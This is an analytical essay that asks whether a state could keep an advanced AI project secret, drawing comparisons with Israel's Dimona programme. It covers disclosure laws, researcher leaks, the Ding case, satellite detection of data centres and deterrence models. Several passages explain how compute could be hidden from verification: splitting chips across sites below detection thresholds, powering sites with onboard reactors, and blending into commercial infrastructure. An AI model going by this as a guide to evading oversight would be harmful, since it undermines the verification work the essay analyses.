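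Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, so a country can let inspectors into its reactors without revealing much about its conventional forces or its banks. Most countries have accepted inspections. Israel has kept inspectors out of Dimona, and its refusal is evidence that its programme is not purely civilian, since most countries with purely civilian programmes let inspectors in.

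AI is not one of the 24. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that are neither weapons nor platforms for them, including semiconductors and high-performance computers. They note that most of these would belong in the dead zone, but that counting them would exaggerate the support for their theory, because states had little reason to limit them in the first place. Their claim that AI belongs in the dead zone is therefore a forecast from the theory. It seems right to me as far as general-purpose models go -

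 a bank and an air force can run identical weights - but it is less certain for models that a military trains for one narrow job.

The two return to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They expect breakthroughs to stay fairly visible, because private companies lead the field and profit from publicity. The events of 2026 mostly support this expectation, since Anthropic and OpenAI announced models they would not sell to the public. But they warn that a state could use this visible commercial sector to cover up military applications. An army that runs a commercial model in an ordinary data centre needs no cover story like Dimona's textile plant, because neither the building nor the software looks out of place.

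CAISI tested the model weights of Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, in detail, but the weights could not have shown who else was running the model. Four months later, in November, the House Homeland Security Committee published a report with an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force.

An army that uses a model anyone can download gets only limited cover from it, because rivals can download the same model and retrain it for military work to see how good it becomes. They would then have a fair idea of the army's tools, though not of its plans. A state that wants to conceal an exceptional capability, rather than the military use of an ordinary one, still needs an unreleased model.

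### Less for the public, more for regulators

Developers have been publishing less about how they build their models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates large developers' disclosures out of 100, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed some criteria between editions, so the scores are not exactly comparable. They found companies especially secretive about training data and compute.

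The evidence that Chinese companies are abandoning open weights is more mixed. Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max in September 2025 without releasing its weights. The House committee believes that open release is a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and that "the monetization phase has begun". Yet a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the strongest open-weight model in Raschka's ranking of 3 December 2026.

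If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, foreign governments would lose their best way to assess Chinese AI. They would have to test models on the developer's servers, where the company could monitor them or close their accounts. UK AISI and CAISI had a hint of this difficulty when they jointly tested Kimi K3. They ran only some of their cyber evaluations because of how the model was hosted, which made their estimate of its overall ability less precise.

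Estimates of how far Chinese models lag vary widely. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that restrictions on chips and distillation could leave them up to nine months behind. Raschka, using a fixed older index, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when it came out. Because the weights are available, outsiders can at least rerun the tests and argue about which ones matter.

Several governments now require developers to disclose more. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety framework and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally,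 including models they have not released. But the summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or national security.

New York and Illinois have disclosure rules of their own, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing the AI Act's compute threshold. The developer must also keep technical documentation, including the compute used in training, which the EU's AI Office can request. European officials can therefore obtain figures that companies no longer publish, even from American companies.

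These laws make it harder for a company to hide a model from regulators, but they do much less to stop a government from hiding one from its rivals. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and its preamble generally excludes models that a developer uses only for its own internal processes. California has little power to make a federal agency publish anything. A company could build a classified model under a government contract and still file accurate reports about everything it sells.

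## Researchers who know, talk and change employers

A company that built a classified model under a government contract would need researchers, some of whom would later leave. Israel's weapons scientists had only one possible employer and worked under strict secrecy laws. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. No such law covers AI. Companies own most of the valuable knowledge and protect it with confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law, but much of it is in the heads of people who can resign.

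Nuclear specialists have occasionally taken their knowledge to new employers too. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the uranium-enrichment company Urenco. He went home in 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, which Pakistan used to build its enrichment programme. But Khan's move was a scandal, whereas AI researchers change employers and countries as a normal part of their careers.

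### Where AI researchers train and work

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) follows up on a sample of 675 researchers with papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those at American institutions, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States and 27% in China. One hundred people in the sample had taken their first degree in China and were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere.

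Ten in a hundred over six years is a low rate, but one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and went back to China in 2023 to found Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3.

The Hoover Institution (2026) studied the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could establish, 53.5% had never had an affiliation outside China. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. This is consistent with Sheehan and Zhuang's findings, because they began with people working in America, while the Hoover study began with people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers and was bound to find many who had gone back. Both studies suggest that more knowledge passes through this channel from the United States to China than the other way. Researchers who have never left China have fewer former colleagues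 abroad to talk to.

Moves between American companies are more common. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2025 Meta hired researchers away from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with very large pay offers. That same year, SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. These moves increase the number of people who could inform a foreign government, though they do not directly inform one.

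The law makes these moves easy. A non-compete clause bars departing employees from joining a competitor for a time. Such clauses are generally void in California, where most of the leading American developers are, as Farella Braun + Martel's *FTC Ban on Non-Competes On Hold* explains. Steptoe's *FTC Abandons National Noncompete Rule but Employer Compliance Risks Remain* lists Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma along with California. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to ban nearly all non-competes nationwide but gave up on 5 September 2025 and now pursues individual companies, according to Paul, Weiss' *FTC Shifts Approach to Non-Compete Enforcement*.

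Other countries are more permissive of non-competes. *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed them for up to a year on some staff in Britain. Much of what a departing researcher knew would be out of date after a year. The American government could therefore slow the spread of secrets considerably by overriding California's rule against them, although non-competes would also have made it harder to start Anthropic.

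### What a departing employee can take

General ideas are the hardest things to protect. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), two consultants interviewed more than 100 specialists, many of them anonymously. Current and former researchers told them that a single insight about algorithms could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improves sixfold a year, so a tenfold gain would equal about 15 months of ordinary progress. Few ideas can be worth that much, and rivals often find the same ones independently. Knowing an idea is also little help in judging how good a particular model is.

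Detailed training methods include the code, the data mixture, the settings that worked and the experiments that failed. One person can remember some of this, but a rival would need the files or several members of the team to reproduce all of it. The methods could save the rival months of work and a lot of money. They would show how the developer trains its models, and perhaps how large the next one will be, but not how well it performs.

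An employee can also reveal only that a strong model exists. This takes one sentence and barely helps a rival build anything, beyond showing that it is possible, but it can expose a hidden lead. Harris and Harris write that they were receiving updates on companies' private training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers. A rumour still leaves doubt, since the rival can't test the model. It would turn a government's secrecy into ambiguity, which a government that only wanted opacity might not mind.

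The weights would help a rival most and reveal the most. Harris and Harris point out that copying a model's weights immediately erases any lead its owner gained by training it, although the thief still needs compute to run it. Nobody can memorise billions of numbers, so an insider has to copy files, which a careful company can restrict and monitor, but not every company is careful. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model online. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that two security flaws, left unfixed for months, would together have let someone access and copy the company's most valuable weights. Nobody has publicly confirmed his account, and their report argues throughout for much tighter security, so it is best to treat the account as an allegation.

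A company can guard its weights with locks and access logs, but these don't stop an employee from telling a friend how good the new model is.

### The Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files to a personal account and continued for almost a year. By June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company in China. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he took more than 1,000 files about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. While he was in China pitching his venture, an intern used his badge to make it seem he was at the office. Ding downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google.

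In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

Less than seven months after the verdict, on 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, which made up half of it, because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the trade-secret thefts. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned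 over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

Vanunu was sentenced to 18 years for exposing a state's nuclear programme, while Ding took a company's engineering plans, so the difference in punishment is partly fair. But it also shows how little ordinary commercial law would do to protect a secret that a government regarded as vital. The files Ding took might have helped a Chinese company train large models, but they contained little about what Google's own models could do.

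### Travel permits and public warnings

Bloomberg reported in May 2026, citing unnamed sources, that AI specialists at private Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, carried by The Straits Times). The government had long restricted nuclear scientists and executives of state firms in this way. It was choosing whom to restrict by their importance to the country as well as their rank.

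In September Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate rules that took effect on 15 September allow the government to stop citizens from leaving the country if they break regulations on importing and exporting technology, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

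These rules make it harder for a Chinese researcher to take a job in California, but they do less to stop one from talking to a visitor or sending a message. They may also encourage ambitious engineers to leave before anyone considers them important enough to restrict.

American employees have been more willing to speak in public. In July 2026, staff of nearly a dozen AI companies issued a warning in an open letter. In September, NDTV reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic before his shares vested, warning that AI could kill all humans. According to KSAT, recently departed employees testified at a New York City Council hearing on AI risks on 5 October. California's transparency act forbids large developers from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities.

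Warnings like these mostly convey what employees fear, and a rival would learn little from them about how to build a model or exactly what it can do. They matter for concealment because they show that some people in these companies will give up money to say what worries them. Someone who thought a secret model was dangerous would have a stronger motive to talk than someone working on a product the public can already test.

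### Secrets that large projects kept

The Manhattan Project is the best evidence that a state can keep a huge workforce ignorant. It employed nearly 130,000 people in mid-1944, most of them building or running plants. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women turned dials on control panels to keep needles within a set range, and nobody told them they were separating uranium isotopes. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

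The Manhattan Project's managers kept it secret from the American public by dividing the work into compartments and telling each person only what the job required. They made an exception at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted his scientists to discuss the whole problem together because he thought they would solve it faster. Two of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed information about the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union closely copied the design for its first nuclear test in 1949, which made it the second country with the bomb.

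Compartments would be harder to maintain in an AI project. An Oak Ridge operator could not learn how powerful the bomb would be by turning a dial, but anyone who uses a model for an afternoon gets a rough idea of what it can do. A state that wants its secret model to write software and find flaws in foreign networks has to let people use it, or at least see the results.

Even employees who say nothing can reveal a project by disappearing from public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. An intelligence agency could watch AI researchers in a similar way, using public sources such as LinkedIn and personal websites, as Sheehan and Zhuang did to trace their 100 people. The proposal for MAIM lists scientists' professional activities among the things rivals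 should monitor, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The article also warns that a spy sent to monitor a rival's progress can steal its methods, which would make such monitoring provocative.

Small groups have kept secrets much better. By 1973 James Ellis and Clifford Cocks, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had worked out public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept this quiet until 1997, but it lost its lead much sooner, because American academics had published the same ideas by 1977. An AI developer could likewise keep a new training method secret and still lose its lead when others discover the method themselves.

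### Fewer people, or none

Automation might make an AI project's inner circle as small as GCHQ's. In September 2026 Anthropic said its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The figure also doesn't measure how many employees know the results. Even so, a project in which AI did most of the research would need fewer people who understood all of it.

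A simple calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose each person who knows about a secret model has a 1% chance each year of telling a rival, regardless of what the others do. If n people know, the chance that none of them has talked after t years is:

chance of no leak = 0.99^(n × t)

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 1% chance of disclosing it each year, a secret known to 200 people has about a 13% chance of lasting one year and a 0.2% chance of lasting three. With 20 people, the chances are 82% and 55%. The 1% is invented, and a careful government might lower it by choosing the right people. But cutting the group to a tenth of its size has about the same effect as making each person a tenth as likely to disclose the secret.

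If a developer automates its research, anyone who steals the model's weights gets a system that can do that research, whereas a thief can't copy a human researcher's brain. The few people left on the project would also each know more, so a foreign intelligence service would learn most of the project's secrets by recruiting just one of them.

### The cost in talent and speed

A state could impose the same controls on AI researchers that it uses for weapons scientists. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, propose adapting government clearances to AI companies, with checks on finances and foreign contacts, repeated vetting, and access only to what each job requires. They also warn that overly strict vetting can slow research and make a company less attractive to the best people. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers,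 as the paper discloses.

The time needed to secure a developer is also a problem. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a developer could defend itself against moderately sophisticated attackers within about a year, and against highly sophisticated ones in two to three. Protection from the best-funded states would take at least five years and require government help. A hidden lead may last only months, so a government would have to begin the security work years before it had a lead to hide.

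The United States would lose a lot of talent. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at frontier developers were born abroad, and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. Many of the foreign-born have become American citizens and could apply for clearances, but officials told the two consultants that Top Secret clearance takes too long. Suspicion also does harm. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

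People a government excludes also take their knowledge with them. In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a leading rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because it suspected him of communist ties. It deported him in 1955, and he later led China's missile programme. A purge of foreign AI researchers could produce several such cases at once.

Even a slowdown that looks modest could erase a secret project's lead. Suppose the project starts seven points ahead on Epoch AI's index and would otherwise match the public rate of 14 points a year. If security rules slow it by a quarter, to 10.5 points a year, public models catch up in two years. Automation could offset some of the slowdown, since AI agents need no clearances and do not have to be persuaded to work at a remote site.

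China could probably keep researchers from passing on what they know more easily than the United States could. It already decides who may travel, and more than half of DeepSeek's traceable authors have never worked abroad. AI Frontiers judges Chinese developers much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, partly because the law requires them to assist the government. The United States could protect its weights and detailed methods better than it does now without driving away most of its researchers. But to keep rivals from hearing that an exceptional model existed, it would have to limit access to a small, vetted group, which would exclude most of the people who could make the best use of the model.

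## Chips, data centres and reactors

A government that has found a small group of people it trusts still has to give them chips, a building to house the chips and a lot of electricity. Writers on AI and security disagree about how much this reveals. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks AI is harder to observe than nuclear weapons. In her chapter of the volume she wrote with colleagues, she writes that AI lacks visible indicators such as missile counts, because the progress that matters lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, is more hopeful, and in *Proving the Negative* (2026) he calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event".

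Kreps and Daley mostly answer different questions. A rival has to detect a project and then infer from what it sees how capable the project's models are. Kreps accepts that compute tracking and energy use can confirm development is under way, while Daley warns that compute will not always be a good proxy for capability. Kreps also favours her case by choosing missile silos as her nuclear example. Satellites can count silos, but Israel's warheads are probably disassembled underground. A closer nuclear comparison for a data centre is the plant where a state makes its bomb material.

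### How American intelligence found Dimona

According to the National Security Archive (2015), the US government first learned of Dimona in the summer of 1960, when an American corporate official mentioned a secret Israeli nuclear project to US diplomats in Tel Aviv. When the American ambassador, Ogden Reid, asked about the site, an Israeli finance ministry official named Addy Cohen improvised an answer. Cohen wrote in 2015 that he may have been the first to call it a textile plant, "but I can assure you that it was not planned".

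By then Israel had been digging at Dimona for two years or more, and its secret nuclear agreement with France was more than three years old. The National Security Archive calls the late discovery a major blunder. In December 1960 the board that coordinated American intelligence asked the CIA to explain the delay. In its 17-page answer, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*, the CIA admitted that some agencies had held information since April 1958, from both spies and open sources, that could have alerted them.

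The agencies also had to decide what Dimona was for. A reactor makes plutonium inside its fuel, but a separation plant must extract it chemically before it can be used in a bomb. On 2 December 1960 an American intelligence committee reported that the Israeli project included such a plant. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes this as the only known American intelligence report to have said so unequivocally. Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* points out that the report did not explain how the committee knew. Later American reports treated whether a separation plant existed as an open question until the late 1960s.

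Presidents Kennedy and Johnson insisted on sending scientists to check Israel's assurance that Dimona was peaceful. The scientists visited several times during the 1960s, guided by their Israeli hosts, and found no proof of weapons work. They certainly missed the underground separation plant, which nobody showed them. An anonymous website, Reference Archive's *Nuclear & Strategic Deception*, describes a fake control room and bricked-up walls, but it is a weak source for those details.

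The visits may even have made things worse. Most officials in the Johnson administration wrongly believed that Israel had no plans to make plutonium for weapons, according to the National Security Archive. Robert Webber, the science attaché in Tel Aviv, was an exception. Henry Kissinger also suspected the truth, and told the embassy he was nearly certain that Israel had begun a weapons project. Israeli scientists had told him that such weapons were necessary and that they knew how to make them.

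Even so, anyone who knew the reactor's power could estimate the most plutonium it might produce. Israel announced that the reactor would produce 24 megawatts (MW) of heat. A reactor of this kind makes roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, so 300 days of operation a year would yield about 7 kilograms, slightly less than the 8 kilograms that inspectors assume for one bomb. Vanunu's 1986 account implied about 40 kilograms a year, which would require a reactor of about 130 MW. Outsiders could therefore badly misjudge the reactor's power, but the rate of one gram per megawatt-day does not change over time.

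Today's agencies would probably detect a secret reactor like Dimona sooner. Allison and Herzog credit international inspectors, satellites and signals intelligence with keeping the odds of undetected proliferation low for much of the time since the Cold War.

### What outsiders can learn about a data centre

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 MW. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, came second with about 946 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The data centre figures are for the power available to the computing hardware, whether or not it is running at full load. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Colossus 2 means between about 680 and 1,320 MW.

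Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to recognise these sites from above. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands beside the building or on its roof, in rows of boxes with fans on top. Most sites also have a line of backup generators and a substation, and warehouses and factories rarely have all three. After press reports that Amazon was building data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they had already studied an Amazon site in Indiana.

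The cooling equipment also provides an estimate of power:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. Their first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips.

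Company announcements about data centres cannot replace satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares the two for sites in Memphis and in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and finds that they do not always match.

The method works in China too. In August 2026 Epoch AI judged in its *satellite explorer* that a building at Huawei's Horinger site, in Inner Mongolia, was operating, because some of its cooling fans had left coloured smears in the image. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan blurs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site's power is 170 MW and its computing capacity is equal to that of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

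Power is only a rough guide to compute, though. Horinger has about 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, only 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips perform fewer operations per watt. A rival that could measure Horinger's electricity use but didn't know its chip type would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half.

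Sales records can help identify the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers can trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them.

Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. SpaceX owns Colossus 2, but the sources Epoch AI lists for the site include an arrangement for Anthropic to use it from June 2026. Satellite images would not have shown the change of user. The same chips can train a new model one day and answer customers' questions the next. Epoch AI often cannot establish who is using a site or how much of it they have. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government has the same difficulty with China, and that it would need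 cloud companies to identify their customers.

A rival would have to see inside to settle the matter, as the American scientists tried to do at Dimona. Daley thinks that monitors would want to know how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are running. This information would also show them how quickly the country could mobilise its computers and where the bottlenecks were. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Armed forces and businesses both use AI widely, which, according to Vaynman and Volpe's theory, makes inspections still harder to accept.

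### Hidden sites

A state could also build a smaller data centre or disguise one. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how the signs of a data centre get weaker at smaller sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
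| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The conclusion that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW rests on thin evidence. It comes from one study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. An intelligence agency might do better. Electricity records are of limited use because smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw a large, steady supply. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines.

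All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could hide a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They expect that investigators could use chip sales to trace all but about a million chips, which sets a rough upper limit on how many could be hidden.

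A site with 100,000 H100s would need about 130 MW. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, doubt that anyone could conceal the power supply, because even public satellite images show the transmission lines that run to plants of comparable size. But the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). A state that put a similar reactor beside an underground data centre would not need transmission lines.

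A data centre with its own reactor would still have to get rid of heat. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a reactor typically discards about twice as much heat as it delivers in electricity. A site using 130 MW of electricity would therefore release nearly 400 MW of heat. The sea or a large river could carry that away, but infrared images might show the warm water.

The state might instead divide the chips among 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would need about 6.5 MW, below Clymer's limit. Training one model across separate sites is difficult because the chips normally exchange huge amounts of data. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, described a Google DeepMind method in which each site does more of the work alone and sends compressed updates while it continues computing. Models with up to 4 billion weights trained this way were about as good as conventionally trained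 ones. Frontier models are far larger, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well for them.

Twenty sites also have twenty sets of neighbours, electricians and suppliers who could reveal them. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest looking for hidden sites in the records of companies that sell data-centre equipment and in social media posts, which could include photographs taken by construction workers.

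### Why compute is a weak guide to capability

Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, thinks governments would be watching too few things under the MAIM proposal, which emphasises a "big three" of compute, chips and data centres. He wants them to watch also for new algorithms, new model architectures, and methods that learn more from less data. Any of these could put a developer ahead without a new building. Conversely, a government might buy many chips for an ordinary national cloud service and alarm its rivals needlessly.

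Arnold's main example is DeepSeek's R1. R1 is built on V3, which the company trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. At 1.3 kW per chip, including its share of the server, the cluster would draw about 2.7 MW, so satellites would probably have missed it if it had stood alone. This only partly supports his warning, because R1 still trailed the best American models.

Research needs even less hardware than training does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) states that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that research requires relatively few chips. A team could therefore discover a better training method at an undetected site, then use it in a large data centre whose existence is already known.

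Better methods steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Suppose a model takes 5 × 10^26 operations to train today. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match that model in two years with about 5.6 × 10^25 operations. If they become six times as efficient each year, the developer would need about 1.4 × 10^25.

The table shows how long the training would take at a 10,000-chip site, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. It assumes that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and averages 40% of that in practice.

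| Start of training | Operations needed (threefold a year) | Days | Operations needed (sixfold a year) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1,447 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1,447 |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10^26 | 482 | 8.3 × 10^25 | 241 |
| In two years | 5.6 × 10^25 | 161 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 40 |

A run that would take this site four years if it started today would take about five months, or about six weeks, if it started two years from now.

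Both rates are uncertain. The sixfold figure is the Epoch AI estimate given earlier. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. The central estimate is close to a threefold reduction a year. Over two years, that range would reduce a requirement of 5 × 10^26 operations to between about 1.8 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the gain appears only in large training runs and that small models have improved far more slowly. If so, a state with a small hidden site would benefit less than the table suggests.

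The frontier also advances during those two years, so the hidden site would have reproduced a model that was two years out of date. According to Epoch AI's *largest data center compute*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about elevenfold growth in two years. If the largest training runs grew as fast and used the same improved algorithms, they would be equivalent to roughly 100 times today's run at a threefold yearly efficiency gain, or nearly 400 times at a sixfold gain.

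Such a model might still be dangerous, but it would not give the state a hidden lead. To get ahead from a small site, a state would need a method its rivals had not discovered, and pictures of the site would not show whether the state had one.

Training compute also doesn't account for abilities gained after training. A reasoning model can solve harder problems if its owner lets it work longer on each one, and Daley notes that this can add new abilities without another training run. A rival watching for the next big run might miss the improvement, because the extra computing would look like heavy customer use.

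An analyst who knew the power of the Dimona reactor in 1965 could work out how much plutonium it was making, and the same calculation would be right today. Estimating AI capability from a data centre's power requires guessing the type of chip, how much of the site is training a model, how good the algorithms are and how long the finished model spends on each problem. Several of those guesses will be out of date within a year.

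Large facilities reveal a project's existence more readily than its progress, but even a secret AI project's existence is less obvious than Dimona's was. Israel had no nuclear power stations, so a large reactor in the desert needed explaining. The United States and China have many large data centres, nearly all with an ordinary commercial purpose. A rival can see how much computing capacity either country has and still not know which building, if any, holds a secret project. A country with few data centres would find it harder to hide one, because the cooling fans of a new 100 MW site would attract attention.

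## Whether doubt about a rival's AI deters or provokes

A government that can count a rival's data centres but cannot tell what runs in them has to act on a guess. It might leave the rival alone, speed up its own AI work or try to sabotage the rival's. Doubt about nuclear weapons has led to both caution and violence. A state that might already have the bomb is dangerous to attack, but Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007 because it did not want to wait to find out what they would produce.

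### Why attackers hesitate

An attacker that thinks its target may have a working nuclear weapon has to consider losing a city, and even a modest chance of that can outweigh whatever it hoped to gain. The target can benefit from this doubt without owning a weapon, which is why Saddam Hussein would not dispel the suspicion that he had some. Silence can also protect a state that has them. A North Korean vice foreign minister told visiting American scientists that if they reported that the North had nuclear weapons, the United States might act against it.

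The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, quote that remark and build a mathematical model of when such doubt is useful. Their model has two players. A is a big power that everyone knows has advanced weapons, and B is a small power that starts without them. The game runs as follows:

1. B decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail.
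2. B learns privately whether the programme worked.
3. B decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and publish what they find.
4. A decides whether to attack.

A cannot see whether B started a programme or has weapons. B does not know how much A wants to attack. A may be a dove, which would not attack even an unarmed B; a hawk, which would attack even an armed B; or an opportunist, which would attack if it knew B was unarmed but not if it knew B was armed. A also does not know whether B's leader is "crazy", meaning he might, for example, give the weapons to terrorists. A would rather fight a crazy leader who has weapons than leave him alone.

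Inspections might seem plainly good for A. But if inspectors always reveal the truth, every opportunist will attack an unarmed B, so B has a strong reason to arm. If B always refuses inspections, some opportunists hold back because they are unsure, and B gets part of the protection without paying for the weapons. B then arms less often. In equilibrium, a B whose leader is not crazy is exactly indifferent between starting a programme and not starting one:

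cost of the programme = chance it succeeds × value of the weapons if A attacks × chance that A attacks

If the chance of attack were any lower, B would not arm. A would then have little to fear and would attack more often. Doubt about whether B is armed therefore deters A only if B does arm some of the time.

An armed B also keeps quiet. A crazy leader has more to gain from being left alone with his weapons, so he has more reason to reveal them. A would therefore take an announcement as a sign that B's leader was crazy, and might attack for that reason.

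An example with invented numbers shows what doubt does and does not achieve. Suppose A's gain from attacking is equally likely to be anything from −50 to 50. B's programme costs 28.8 and works 80% of the time. If A attacks, B loses 100 without weapons but only 10 with them, and B's weapons would also inflict a loss of 50 on A. There is a 10% chance that B's leader is crazy. If A leaves an armed B alone, A loses 100 if the leader is crazy and 10 if not. Inspections cost almost nothing.

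| | B always reveals the truth | B never does |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a normal leader starts a programme | 100% | 49% |
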